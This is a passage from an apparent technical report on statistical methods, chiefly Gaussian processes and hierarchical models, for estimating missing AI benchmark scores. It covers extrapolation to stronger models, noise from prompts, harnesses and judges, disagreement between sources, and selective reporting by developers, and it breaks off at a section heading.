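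Once models have reached the ceiling, no transform can recover the differences between them. With question-level results, an analyst can instead drop the questions that no longer separate strong models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* removes every question that the three strongest models from the preceding semester all answered correctly, then re-estimates each model's ability from the remaining questions. This could make those three models look slightly weaker than they are next to newer ones, since some questions remain only because one of the three was unlucky.

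### Ability that rises with release date

Ho and colleagues estimate frontier progress at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, one year would take the best score on the invented benchmark from 50% to 90%. A constant mean, averaged over several years of models, is therefore far too low for the newest ones.

The natural fix is to put the trend into the mean function, for example $m(t)=\beta_0+\beta_1 t$ for release date $t$, and let the GP model departures from that line. Far from the data, predictions then return to the line rather than to the historical average. This works better on the logit scale, because a straight line through raw scores eventually passes 100%.

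But the estimated trend describes models that set a record when they came out. Labs also release small, cheap models that fall well below it, so predictions based only on release date would be too high for them. The slope can change too. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one break and found it in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Extending the earlier slope for a year past the break would have given a prediction 0.34 units too low, about three times the margin of error on the overall slope.

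Ho and colleagues' forecast using only data up to September 2024 also slightly underestimated what followed, probably because of the rise of reasoning models. They picked that date because it was unfavourable. Such a change is hard to spot early. On simulated data with perfectly steady progress, their detection method wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

### Columns that change their meaning

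A benchmark can keep its name while the quantity it measures changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracked Artificial Analysis's index, which has had three named versions since 2024. The company also re-based the index at least five more times without changing its name. Each re-base cut the typical model's score to between 56% and 88% of its old value, so a score of 60 would have fallen to between 34 and 53. A GP with a single column for the index would treat that drop as information about the models.

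*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* handles this by going back to the underlying benchmark results and giving each version of a benchmark its own column. A new version starts when more than half of the models present in two consecutive snapshots change score and the median change is at least one point. The rule is sensible, but it spreads the same scores over more columns, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos's benchmark table already has only about 20 scores per column.

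Leaks of benchmark questions into training data are harder to catch. They can raise later models' scores without any improvement in the skill, but they change no existing scores, so a rule that compares snapshots would miss them. Among models that trained on the leaked questions, the average score rises and the correlation with other benchmarks probably falls, but outsiders seldom know which models those are. An analyst could start a new column at a suspected leak date, but that would be a hand-set judgment about which old scores still count.

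### Predictions beyond the strongest model

Suppose a GP over capability has an RBF kernel and a constant mean of 0. The strongest model so far has a standardised score of 2, or two standard deviations above average, and we ignore noise. The table shows the GP's predictions for stronger models from that one score. The last column assumes that scores keep rising by 1 for every length scale of capability.

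| Length scales beyond the strongest model | Correlation with it | Prediction | Upper end of 90% interval | Score if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 ± 0.80 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 ± 0.99 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 ± 1.00 | 1.7 | 5 |

A model far better than all earlier ones has the same predicted score as an average model. The interval widens, but its centre is too low, so its upper end falls as the model gets stronger. Adding another known model, one length scale below the strongest and with a score of 1, raises the first prediction only to 1.29. The convex-hull rule in Ferguson and colleagues' code avoids such errors only by making no prediction.

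Another option is a kernel whose length scale varies. The Gibbs kernel does this with a function $\ell(x)$:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right).$$

If $\ell$ is constant, this kernel reduces to the RBF kernel. For raw scores, $\ell(x)$ could be short where a benchmark's curve is steep and long where it is flat. This helps within the range of the data, but outside that range there are no measurements to set $\ell(x)$, and the prediction still returns to the mean. A linear kernel, proportional to $x\,x'$, does better there because it continues the trend and its variance keeps growing with distance. It only makes sense if the trend is a straight line, which is another reason to use logits.

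A kernel built from correlations between benchmarks behaves differently because it uses the new model's own scores. If a model scores 4 on benchmark A, and A correlates 0.8 with the target, the estimate for the target is 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But if the whole new generation has moved up by 4 on both benchmarks, this model is average for its generation, and the best estimate is 4. The 90% interval still contains 4, so the error is easy to miss in a single case. The GP will tend to underestimate every model in that generation, though, so averaging over them won't remove the error.

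### Tests on stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how accurately prediction methods estimate benchmark scores when the new models are stronger than the known ones. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with question-by-question results for at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a new model's score on the full benchmark using at most 50 of its answers. One test split the models randomly into known and new. The other used the weakest half as the known models and the top 30% as the new ones. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

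| Method | New models similar to known ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a random sample of questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank completion (PCA) | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The simple regression baseline picks 50 questions at random and learns from the known models how answers to them relate to the full score. On similar models it beat most of the more elaborate methods, with an average of 37% less error than plain sampling. On stronger models its error was about three times that of plain sampling.

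When the new model answered 200 questions instead of 50, the regression's error on stronger models barely fell, to 11.1 points, while the error of plain sampling fell to 2.0. The regression's remaining error is mostly bias, because the relationship that holds among weak models doesn't hold among strong ones.

GP-IRT combines an item response model, which uses an S-curve for each question, with a weighted average of the answers. Despite its name, it does not use Gaussian processes. It held up much better than the regressions, which is some evidence for building the S-curve into the mean function.

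AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) lost even less. It predicts the new model's result on each question from the known models' results, then corrects the sample average:

$$\hat s=\bar s_{\text{sample}}+\frac{N-n}{N}\big(\bar g_{\text{rest}}-\bar g_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $n$ is the number in the sample, $\bar s_{\text{sample}}$ is the model's actual average on the sample, and the two $\bar g$ terms are the average predictions for the untested and tested questions. If every prediction is 10 points too low, the error cancels. AIPW beat plain sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even when the new models were stronger. But the correction can't be calculated for an empty cell in a score table, because there is no sample.

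*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) repeated the test with a method closer to a GP. It used kernel ridge regression, which predicts a score as $\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, the formula for a GP's mean when every measurement has the same noise variance $\lambda$. The test used 30 known models and a tenth of the questions on seven benchmarks. The average error was 1.5 points when the target models were similar to the known ones. For targets from the top 30%, it rose to 7.6 when the known models came from the bottom 70%, and to 10.5 when they came from the weaker half. The error of plain sampling rose only from 2.8 to 3.1. Kernel ridge regression also ranked the strong models less accurately than plain sampling did.

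When Bowyer and colleagues instead left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen, the average error stayed at 1.5 points. In this test, predictions were less accurate for stronger models, but not for models from an unfamiliar developer. Their kernel, $(\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{x}'+1)^2$ for two models' lists of answers, isn't stationary and doesn't pull distant predictions back to the mean as an RBF kernel does, so replacing the RBF kernel is not enough to fix the problem with stronger models.

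Both studies predicted a benchmark from its own questions, whereas filling in a score table requires predicting one benchmark from others. The evidence on predicting across benchmarks is less alarming. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models significantly less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third. Still, with five known scores per model, their median error for 27 newly released models was 4.8 points. Several of those models were small versions, so this tested later models more than stronger ones.

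### New benchmarks on which every model scores near zero

The same problem affects new benchmarks that are too hard for any current model. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them lie on the flat part of the S-curve.

Scores near zero don't reveal the slope of a benchmark's S-curve. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.65 and scores 1% on a new benchmark. The S-curve then requires $\alpha(C-D)=-4.6$, which many combinations of slope and difficulty satisfy. If the slope is 9.2, the difficulty is 3.15, and with capability growing by 0.55 units a year, the best model would reach 50% in 11 months. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is 4.95 and reaching 50% would take more than four years. Epoch AI likewise interprets a steep curve in its index as a sign that a benchmark will saturate quickly.

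Scores near zero also set only a lower limit on the difficulty. They can rule out a difficulty of 3, which would predict scores well above zero, but they can't distinguish 10 from 50, because both predict scores of almost exactly zero. When many parameter values fit the scores about equally well, the estimate depends largely on the penalty for large parameter values in Ho and colleagues' fit. For the example above, the penalty is smallest at a slope of about 2.7 and a difficulty of about 4.35. If the true slope were 4.6, the true difficulty would be 3.65, and the fit would overstate the wait by more than a year.

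Lucky guesses and a few easy questions can make the curve look shallower than it is. Suppose two models half a unit apart get 1 and 2 questions right out of 100. A curve through those scores has a slope of 1.4 and puts a score of 50% five years away for the stronger model. If that model had answered one more question correctly, the estimate would be less than three years.

A GP with a constant mean on raw scores would do worse still. If the scores so far average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the GP takes its mean and variance from them, its 90% interval for a much stronger model ends at about 2%. The interval is narrow because the earlier models all scored near zero, but their scores are little evidence of how much a better model's score could vary.

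### Whether the intervals widen enough

Wide intervals would make these errors less harmful, since a reader who sees a prediction of 40% plus or minus 40 points can tell that it is very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues measured the size of the errors, not how often intervals contained the true score, but their results show roughly how much wider the intervals would have to be. In Bowyer and colleagues' test, the root-mean-square error (which gives large misses extra weight) rose from 1.9 points for similar models to 11.4 for stronger ones. An interval with the right width for similar models, about 3 points either side, would miss the true scores of most stronger models. It would need to be about six times as wide, or centred on a more accurate prediction.

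Existing checks of prediction intervals mostly use models like those in the training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) built 95% prediction intervals for scores from two Open LLM Leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. It left the test model's close relatives out of the training data, but the test model was not necessarily stronger than all the models that remained. The width of the intervals comes mainly from the scatter of scores around their expected values. Uncertainty in the fit contributes much less, and it is the part that should grow when a model lies beyond the data, so the intervals might not widen much for such a model.

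Zeng and Papailiopoulos set the width of their intervals from errors on other hidden scores in the same table. This gives the right coverage if new errors resemble old ones, but the errors may differ for a model stronger than any in the table. No 2026 study appears to have checked the coverage of a GP's intervals on such models.

An interval that accounts for every uncertainty can also be badly calibrated. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* put a Gaussian distribution on both the difficulty and the slope of each question and checked the result against held-out answers. Because the two are multiplied in the S-curve, their combined variance became too large for the approximation. Fixing the slope at its best estimate restored good calibration on those answers. But when every model fails a new benchmark, the slope is the main unknown, and fixing it would make the difficulty look far more certain than it is.

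## Noise models: sampling error, test settings and differences between labs

Even with a good kernel, a Gaussian process (GP) can give intervals that are too narrow, because their width also depends on the noise matrix $\Sigma$. Few publishers of benchmark scores report the errors needed to specify $\Sigma$.

Suppose source $s$ reports a score $y$ for model $m$ on benchmark $b$. A simple noise model is

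$$y=f_{mb}+q+r+h+a_s.$$

Here $f_{mb}$ is true performance, $q$ is the error due to which questions the benchmark happens to contain, $r$ is run-to-run randomness, $h$ is the effect of the test setting, and $a_s$ is the source offset, an error that all or many of the source's scores share. Selective reporting affects which scores reach the table but doesn't add a term, so an analyst's estimates of the missing scores can be wrong even if every variance is correct.

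### Questions and repeated runs

If a model answers $N$ independent questions once each and gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error from $q$ and $r$ together is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, has only 89 tasks, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 5.2 points.

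Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two causes. Let $V_q$ be how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and $V_r$ the average variance of its results on the same question. With $K$ runs of every question, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_q+V_r/K}{N}}.$$

For right-or-wrong answers, $V_q+V_r=p(1-p)$, which gives the simpler formula when $K=1$. Suppose a model scores 70% on 500 questions, with $V_q=0.09$ and $V_r=0.12$. The error is 2.0 points with one run and 1.4 with eight. More runs can't bring it below 1.3, because they use the same questions.

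Whether $V_q$ counts as noise depends on what the column is meant to measure. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on the larger population is inconclusive.

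The distinction also affects $\Sigma$ when two sources run the same questions. If $f_{mb}$ is performance on exactly those questions, $q$ is zero. If it is performance on similar questions, both sources share the error $q$, and $\Sigma$ needs an off-diagonal entry for it. Treating the errors as independent would wrongly imply that averaging many such sources removes the error from the choice of questions.

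When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when their scores are compared. Wang found that run-to-run noise is then usually larger than question noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with middling scores must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant if each answers once and the analyst compares only the totals. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Published score tables contain only totals, so their users can't compare models this way.

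### Prompts, harnesses and judges

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the setting to this calculation by treating the prompt as a random draw from many reasonable prompts. For one model at one temperature (a setting for how random its output is), with $N$ questions, $V$ prompts and $R$ repeats, the core of the formula is

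$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NVR}.$$

Adding questions shrinks every error term except the one for prompts. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points and a developer uses only one prompt, the standard error stays above 2 points however long the test is. Messing demonstrated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, using AI models as judges instead of the voters. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for that judge and prompt.

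The effect of test settings varies widely. On MMLU, four prompts gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in Messing's analysis. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were incomplete. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. A Gaussian error term fits this pattern poorly, because most settings make little difference and a few fail outright.

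Messing scored AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with a panel of three AI judges. Differences between the judges made up 44% of the variance, and prompt wording made up less than 0.5%. A noise variance estimated on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't apply to a benchmark scored by AI judges.

For agents, the main concern is the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it through a task. Messing reanalysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. After allowing for the average quality of each model and each harness, scores for individual model-harness pairs still differed from their expected values with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, while Messing's intervals,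 which include variation from the harness, separate none.

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that switching from one harness to another on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude Opus model and lowered that of another. A single offset per source can't describe this, so the noise model needs a further term, $v_{ms}$, for a source's error on a particular model.

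Some differences between harnesses are much larger than we would expect from any of these variances. Batzner and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA 65B had reported MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% from different harnesses. They also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, and compared the results question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with random variation in the answers. Two other benchmarks had errors that someone has to read the logs to find. On one, the same recipe had selected different examples because the order of the rows in the data had changed. On the other, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, all scored zero.

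Scores may also differ because they are defined differently. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was 5.47 with one script and 8.79 with another. The total prediction loss was identical, but one script divided it by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other by the number of words. An analyst who knows this can convert one figure into the other exactly, whereas a GP would model the gap as noise.

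### How often sources disagree

Every Eval Ever is also a public repository, and in May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Its records have a field for whether the developer or an outside party ran the test, which an analyst needs to estimate source offsets. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used the repository's format and data to analyse about 102,000 results. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model–benchmark pairs.

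When different organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (52%). Among all pairs with results from more than one party, the share was 7.2%, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which comparisons are included.

The threshold also ignores sampling error. If two testers each gave a model 200 different questions and its true score was 70%, their results would differ by more than five points over a quarter of the time by chance alone. With 1,000 questions each, they would differ by that much less than 2% of the time. The 52% therefore reflects chance, settings and offsets together, and nobody can separate them without knowing how many questions are behind each score.

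If publishers reported their test settings, an analyst could estimate the effect of each one and remove it from the noise. Reuel and colleagues found no reported temperature for 94% of the results they examined and no reported limit on answer length for 96%. For the 180 pairs reported by both the developer and an outside party, the developers' records contained none of these basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 17% of them on average. For most published scores, the effect of the settings, $h$, therefore has to be included in the random error.

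### Two reports of the same score

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 82% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and an outside tester reports 74%. The standard errors from sampling are 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference. If both used the same questions, chance is an even less likely explanation, because the choice of questions affects both scores equally.

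| Rule | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by sampling error | 78.5 ± 0.9 | The sources measure the same quantity and differ only through sampling |
| Adding a between-source variance | 78.0 ± 4.0 | Each source has its own offset, and offsets average zero |
| Equal mixture | Peaks at 74 and 82 | One source is right, and each is equally likely to be |

Weighting by sampling error gives a 90% interval from 77 to 80, which excludes both reported scores. The interval is narrow because the variance formula does not account for the gap between the scores.

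The between-source variance, $\tau^2$, is the variance of offsets from one source to another. For two scores a distance $d$ apart, with sampling errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, a standard estimate is

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{d^2-\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2}=\frac{64-3.4}{2}=30.3,$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The offsets then have a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Each score's variance becomes $\hat\tau^2+\sigma_i^2$, and because $\hat\tau^2$ is so much larger than the sampling variances, the two weights are almost equal. A tester with 100,000 questions would get hardly more weight than one with 1,000, since a longer test doesn't reduce an offset.

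The ±4.0 is very uncertain because it is estimated from a single gap. If each source is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the other, the true value lies between 74 and 82 only half the time. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4.0, it would lie there 68% of the time.

The mixture, which Ferguson and colleagues used for seven conflicting experiments, gives a probability of about 1% that the true score lies in the middle, between 77 and 79, compared with 20% under the between-source variance. The mixture makes sense if only one of the two testers made a mistake, but if both settings were slightly unusual in opposite directions, the true score is probably near the middle.

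These two numbers determine only the difference between the offsets, about 8 points, so they can't show who is biased. The developer's figure may be 8 points too high, the tester's 8 points too low, or both may be wrong. Developers have a reason to choose flattering settings, but they also know how to run their models properly. Strict grading by an outsider can also lower a model's score because of the format of its answers, as Yi-34B-Chat's below-chance score in Epoch's own runs shows.

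If an analyst assumes that developers' offsets have a standard deviation of 6 points and outside testers' offsets have one of 2, the estimate becomes 75.1 ± 2.3. Swapping the two standard deviations moves it to 81.0. Choosing these standard deviations is another way of setting weights by hand, and the analyst can't check them using only the pair of scores.

### Errors that a lab's scores share

An offset does more damage when one source supplies many scores. Suppose a lab publishes ten scores, each with a separate error of 2 points, and all ten also share an error of 3 points. The variance of their average is

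$$3^2+\frac{2^2}{10}=9.4,$$

so the average has an error of 3.1 points. An analyst who treats all the errors as independent would calculate $\sqrt{(9+4)/10}=1.1$ points. Even a thousand scores from this lab would leave an error of 3.

The mistake also changes the weights. If the ten scores are repeated measurements of one quantity, and another lab has measured it once with errors of the same sizes, treating all the errors as independent gives the first lab ten times the weight of the second. The correct ratio is 13/9.4, or about 1.4.

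In a GP, the remedy is to put the shared errors into the noise matrix. For scores $i$ and $j$, a suitable entry is

$$\Sigma_{ij}=\sigma_i^2\,[i=j]+\tau^2\,[s_i=s_j]+\kappa^2\,[s_i=s_j,\;m_i=m_j],$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is for the score's separate error, $\tau^2$ for the source offset, and $\kappa^2$ for the source's error on a particular model. The form assumes that an offset is the same on every benchmark. That is doubtful on raw scores, because a generous harness can't add five points to a score of 98%, and more plausible on the logit scale.

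Shared errors help when comparing models, because they cancel in the difference between two scores. In this example, the gap between two models has an error of 2.8 points if the same lab tested both and 5.1 points if different labs did. But the errors cancel only if the lab ran both models itself. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only 8 reran the models they compared against in one setup. Another 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. An analyst who records a report's publisher as the source of every score in its tables will therefore assume that errors cancel when they often don't.

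### Peelle's puzzle

Shared errors can also mislead a correct formula if the analyst enters them as percentages. Suppose two measurements of one quantity are 1.5 and 1.0, each with a separate error of 10%, and both share a scale error of 20%. Taking the percentages of the readings gives

$$\Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}0.15^2+0.30^2&0.30\times0.20\\0.30\times0.20&0.10^2+0.20^2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.1125&0.06\\0.06&0.05\end{bmatrix}.$$

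The weights that minimize the estimate's stated variance are −0.24 and 1.24. They give an estimate of 0.88 ± 0.22, which is below both measurements. Physicists call this result Peelle's puzzle, after Robert Peelle, who described it in 1987.

This happens because the matrix sets the shared error at 20% of each reading, which is 0.30 for the reading of 1.5 and 0.20 for the reading of 1.0. In the formula, the gap between the readings then counts as evidence that this error has pushed both of them up. But a scale error multiplies both readings by the same factor, so it can't make one 50% larger than the other. In Valassi and Chierici's example, the negative weight was correct because the second measurement's error really was about twice as large.

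The analyst can repair the calculation by applying the percentage errors to a common estimate instead of to each reading. Both measurements then have equal errors and weights, and the result is 1.25 ± 0.27. Working with logarithms gives a similar result, 1.22, because a scale error adds the same amount to both logarithms.

Even without a shared error, a related mistake can arise from using each benchmark score to estimate its own sampling variance. Suppose two testers each use 100 different questions, and a model gets 98 right in one test and 92 in the other. Calculating the variance $p(1-p)/N$ from each score gives the higher one almost four times as much weight, and the combined estimate is 96.7%. But the model got 190 of the 200 questions right, which is 95%. The 98% looked more precise only because it was higher. Using 95% to calculate both variances gives the tests equal weight and a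 combined estimate of 95%.

### Estimating the variances with a hierarchical model

The between-source variance of 30.3 came from one gap. With many sources, a hierarchical model can estimate such variances along with everything else. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In its simplest form, a model gets $c_j$ of $n_j$ questions right in domain $j$, and

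$$c_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma_\delta^2).$$

The binomial distribution accounts for sampling error, so a domain with more questions automatically provides more evidence. The normal distribution links the domains and, like the lab term in a kernel, moves estimates based on little data towards the overall level $\mu$, which statisticians call partial pooling. The smaller $\sigma_\delta$ is, the further these estimates move.

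In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall level about midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues regard this as the intuitive answer, and it is sensible if the two domains matter equally. But treating them as equal is a value weight, introduced by making "domain" a level of the model.

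The model also needs prior distributions for its variances. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 logits for the spread between domains, which is about 2.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. Coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8 logits, and thousands of answers were easily enough to outweigh the prior. The prior would matter far more with only two sources. The scores of 82% and 74% are 0.47 logits apart. The most probable spread between sources is 0.32 logits without a prior and 0.15 with this one. If sources really do differ as much as those two scores suggest, this prior would make the interval for the true score much too narrow.

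Another part of HiBayES deals with repeated attempts at the same task. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, models tended to pass all their attempts at a task or fail all of them. A binomial distribution with one success rate for every task doesn't fit this, so Luettgau and colleagues let each task have its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a concentration $\varphi$. For $n$ attempts per task, the variance is larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor of

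$$1+\frac{n-1}{\varphi+1}.$$

With 10 attempts at each of 165 tasks and an invented $\varphi$ of 1, the factor is 5.5. The error of a 50% score is then 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 if all 1,650 attempts were independent. Luettgau and colleagues found that the beta version predicted the GAIA data better. They also included reasoning effort as a variable. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks, so one fixed correction for this setting can't work for all models either.

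A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the hierarchical approach with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. The hierarchical approach's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

None of the examples in the 2025 paper estimates an offset between labs, because the UK AI Security Institute ran all the tests itself. Its *HiBayES* software page describes the package as designed for logs from Inspect, the institute's own evaluation software. A version for published score tables would need an offset for each source, $a_s\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2)$, and would have to estimate $\tau$ from the few cells with scores from more than one source.

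### Selective reporting

A developer can try several settings and publish the best result. If $K$ attempts have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the published score is too high on average by

$$\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big],$$

where each $Z$ is a standard normal number. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two attempts and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the bias is about 2.0 points for two attempts and 5.4 for ten. Anyone who knows $K$ and $\sigma$ can subtract it, but developers rarely publish the number of attempts.

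Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch. Messing calculates that choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would add 10 Elo points with the site's typical number of votes, and 41 if a single AI judge with a single prompt replaced the voters. More votes reduce the noise from voters, but a single judge's biases remain however many comparisons it makes, and a developer can select variants that benefit from them.

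This kind of selection can look like a source offset. If a developer publishes the best of ten scores, outsiders who rerun the test will get a lower score on average, even if the developer's settings were fair. An analyst who treats the gap as a fixed offset might subtract it from scores the developer hadn't selected, making them too low.

Developers can also leave out whole benchmarks. Suppose results follow a standard normal distribution and developers publish only those above the average of 0. The published results have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. A Gaussian 90% interval fitted to them runs from −0.19 to 1.79 and contains 93% of the published results but only 15% of the unpublished ones. A test on held-out published scores would miss this problem, because those scores went through the same selection.

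A model's other scores reduce the bias from unreported results, since they show whether the model is generally strong or weak. They don't help if the developer left out a benchmark because the model did unexpectedly badly on it. For a GP to fill the gaps correctly, the chance that a score is missing can depend on the reported scores, but not on the missing score itself. No test on the table alone can confirm this.

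The independent results in Epoch AI's index reduce the bias from selective reporting, because they are published regardless of the outcome. But some results come only from the developer. Reuel and colleagues found this most often on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rarely on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Selective reporting is therefore hardest to detect on agentic benchmarks, where differences between harnesses are also large.

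### What repeated independent tests could identify

The most useful new data would come from several evaluators testing the same models on the same benchmark. Their scores could then follow

$$y_{ms}=\theta_m+a_s+v_{ms}+e_{ms},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's true score and $e_{ms}$ is the remaining random error. Each model that two sources have both tested gives an estimate of the difference between their offsets. If $v$ and $e$ together have a standard deviation of 4 points, one shared model determines that difference to within 5.7 points, and ten determine it to within 1.8. Repeated runs by one source would show how much of the 4 points is random.

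More shared models wouldn't show how much sources differ in general, because the number of sources limits how precisely we can estimate $\tau$. If the offsets are well measured, we can estimate $\tau$ to within about 50% with three sources and 16% with twenty. Only a handful of organisations test frontier models across many benchmarks, so the estimate will probably stay rough for some time.

Even a complete table of models and evaluators doesn't determine the zero point of the offsets, just as benchmark scores don't determine the zero point of capability in the index of Ho and colleagues. The analyst has to choose a reference, such as a published prompt and harness that define what the benchmark measures. Some of the bias then disappears by definition, because a developer who used a different harness measured something else.

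Evaluators can check whether different settings caused the gap by rerunning the test with the other lab's settings. Here, the outside tester who got 74% could run the model with the prompt and harness the developer used to get 82%. If the model then scores about 82%, the settings explain the gap, and both reports accurately described different tests. If it still scores about 74%, the cause is more likely to be an undocumented difference or a selectively reported result. This check requires the developer's full settings, which few developers publish.

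To detect selective publication, an evaluator could choose empty cells at random, run those tests and compare the results with the GP's predictions. Rerunning published benchmarks can't detect it, because reruns don't fill the missing cells. If single predictions typically miss by 5 points, 20 such tests would measure the average bias to within about 1.1 points. The choice has to be random because evaluators who pick benchmarks they find interesting add their own selection bias.

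Such data remain scarce. Of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed*, only 8 include any evaluation by a third party. Outside evaluators can also share errors. If two of them use the same harness or the same faulty answer key, $\Sigma$ should include a covariance between their scores, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the developer's figure is wrong.

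## Setting hyperparameters and checking calibration with pseudodata

The weights depend on the length scales, the kernel variance, the noise of each benchmark and, if shared errors are modelled, the source-offset variance $\tau^2$. An analyst can estimate all of these hyperparameters from the score table instead of choosing them by hand, but the estimates may be poor, and the intervals should be wide enough to allow for that.

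### The marginal likelihood

The usual measure of how well hyperparameters suit the data is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP assigns to the observed scores. For hyperparameters $\theta$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta)=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{y}-\tfrac12\log|C|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi,\qquad C=K+\Sigma.$$

The first term measures fit and drops when the scores are surprising under the assumed covariances. The second penalizes flexibility. The determinant $|C|$ grows with the range of score combinations that the GP makes plausible, and a GP that spreads its probability over a wide range gives little to any one combination. The third term depends only on the number of scores.

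Suppose an analyst wants to know whether true performance on the near-duplicate benchmarks A and B from the earlier example has a correlation of 0.95 or zero. The table gives the two terms for one model's pair of scores, with a noise variance of 0.1.

| Assumed correlation | Flexibility term | Fit term if the scores are 1 and 1 | Fit term if the scores are 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
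| 0.95 | +0.59 | −0.49 | −6.67 |

The data are three times as probable under the high correlation if the model scores 1 on both, but about 160 times less probable if it scores 1 and −1. Re-estimating the hyperparameters from contradictory scores therefore lowers the correlation or raises the noise, which widens the interval.

### Length scale and noise explain the same scores

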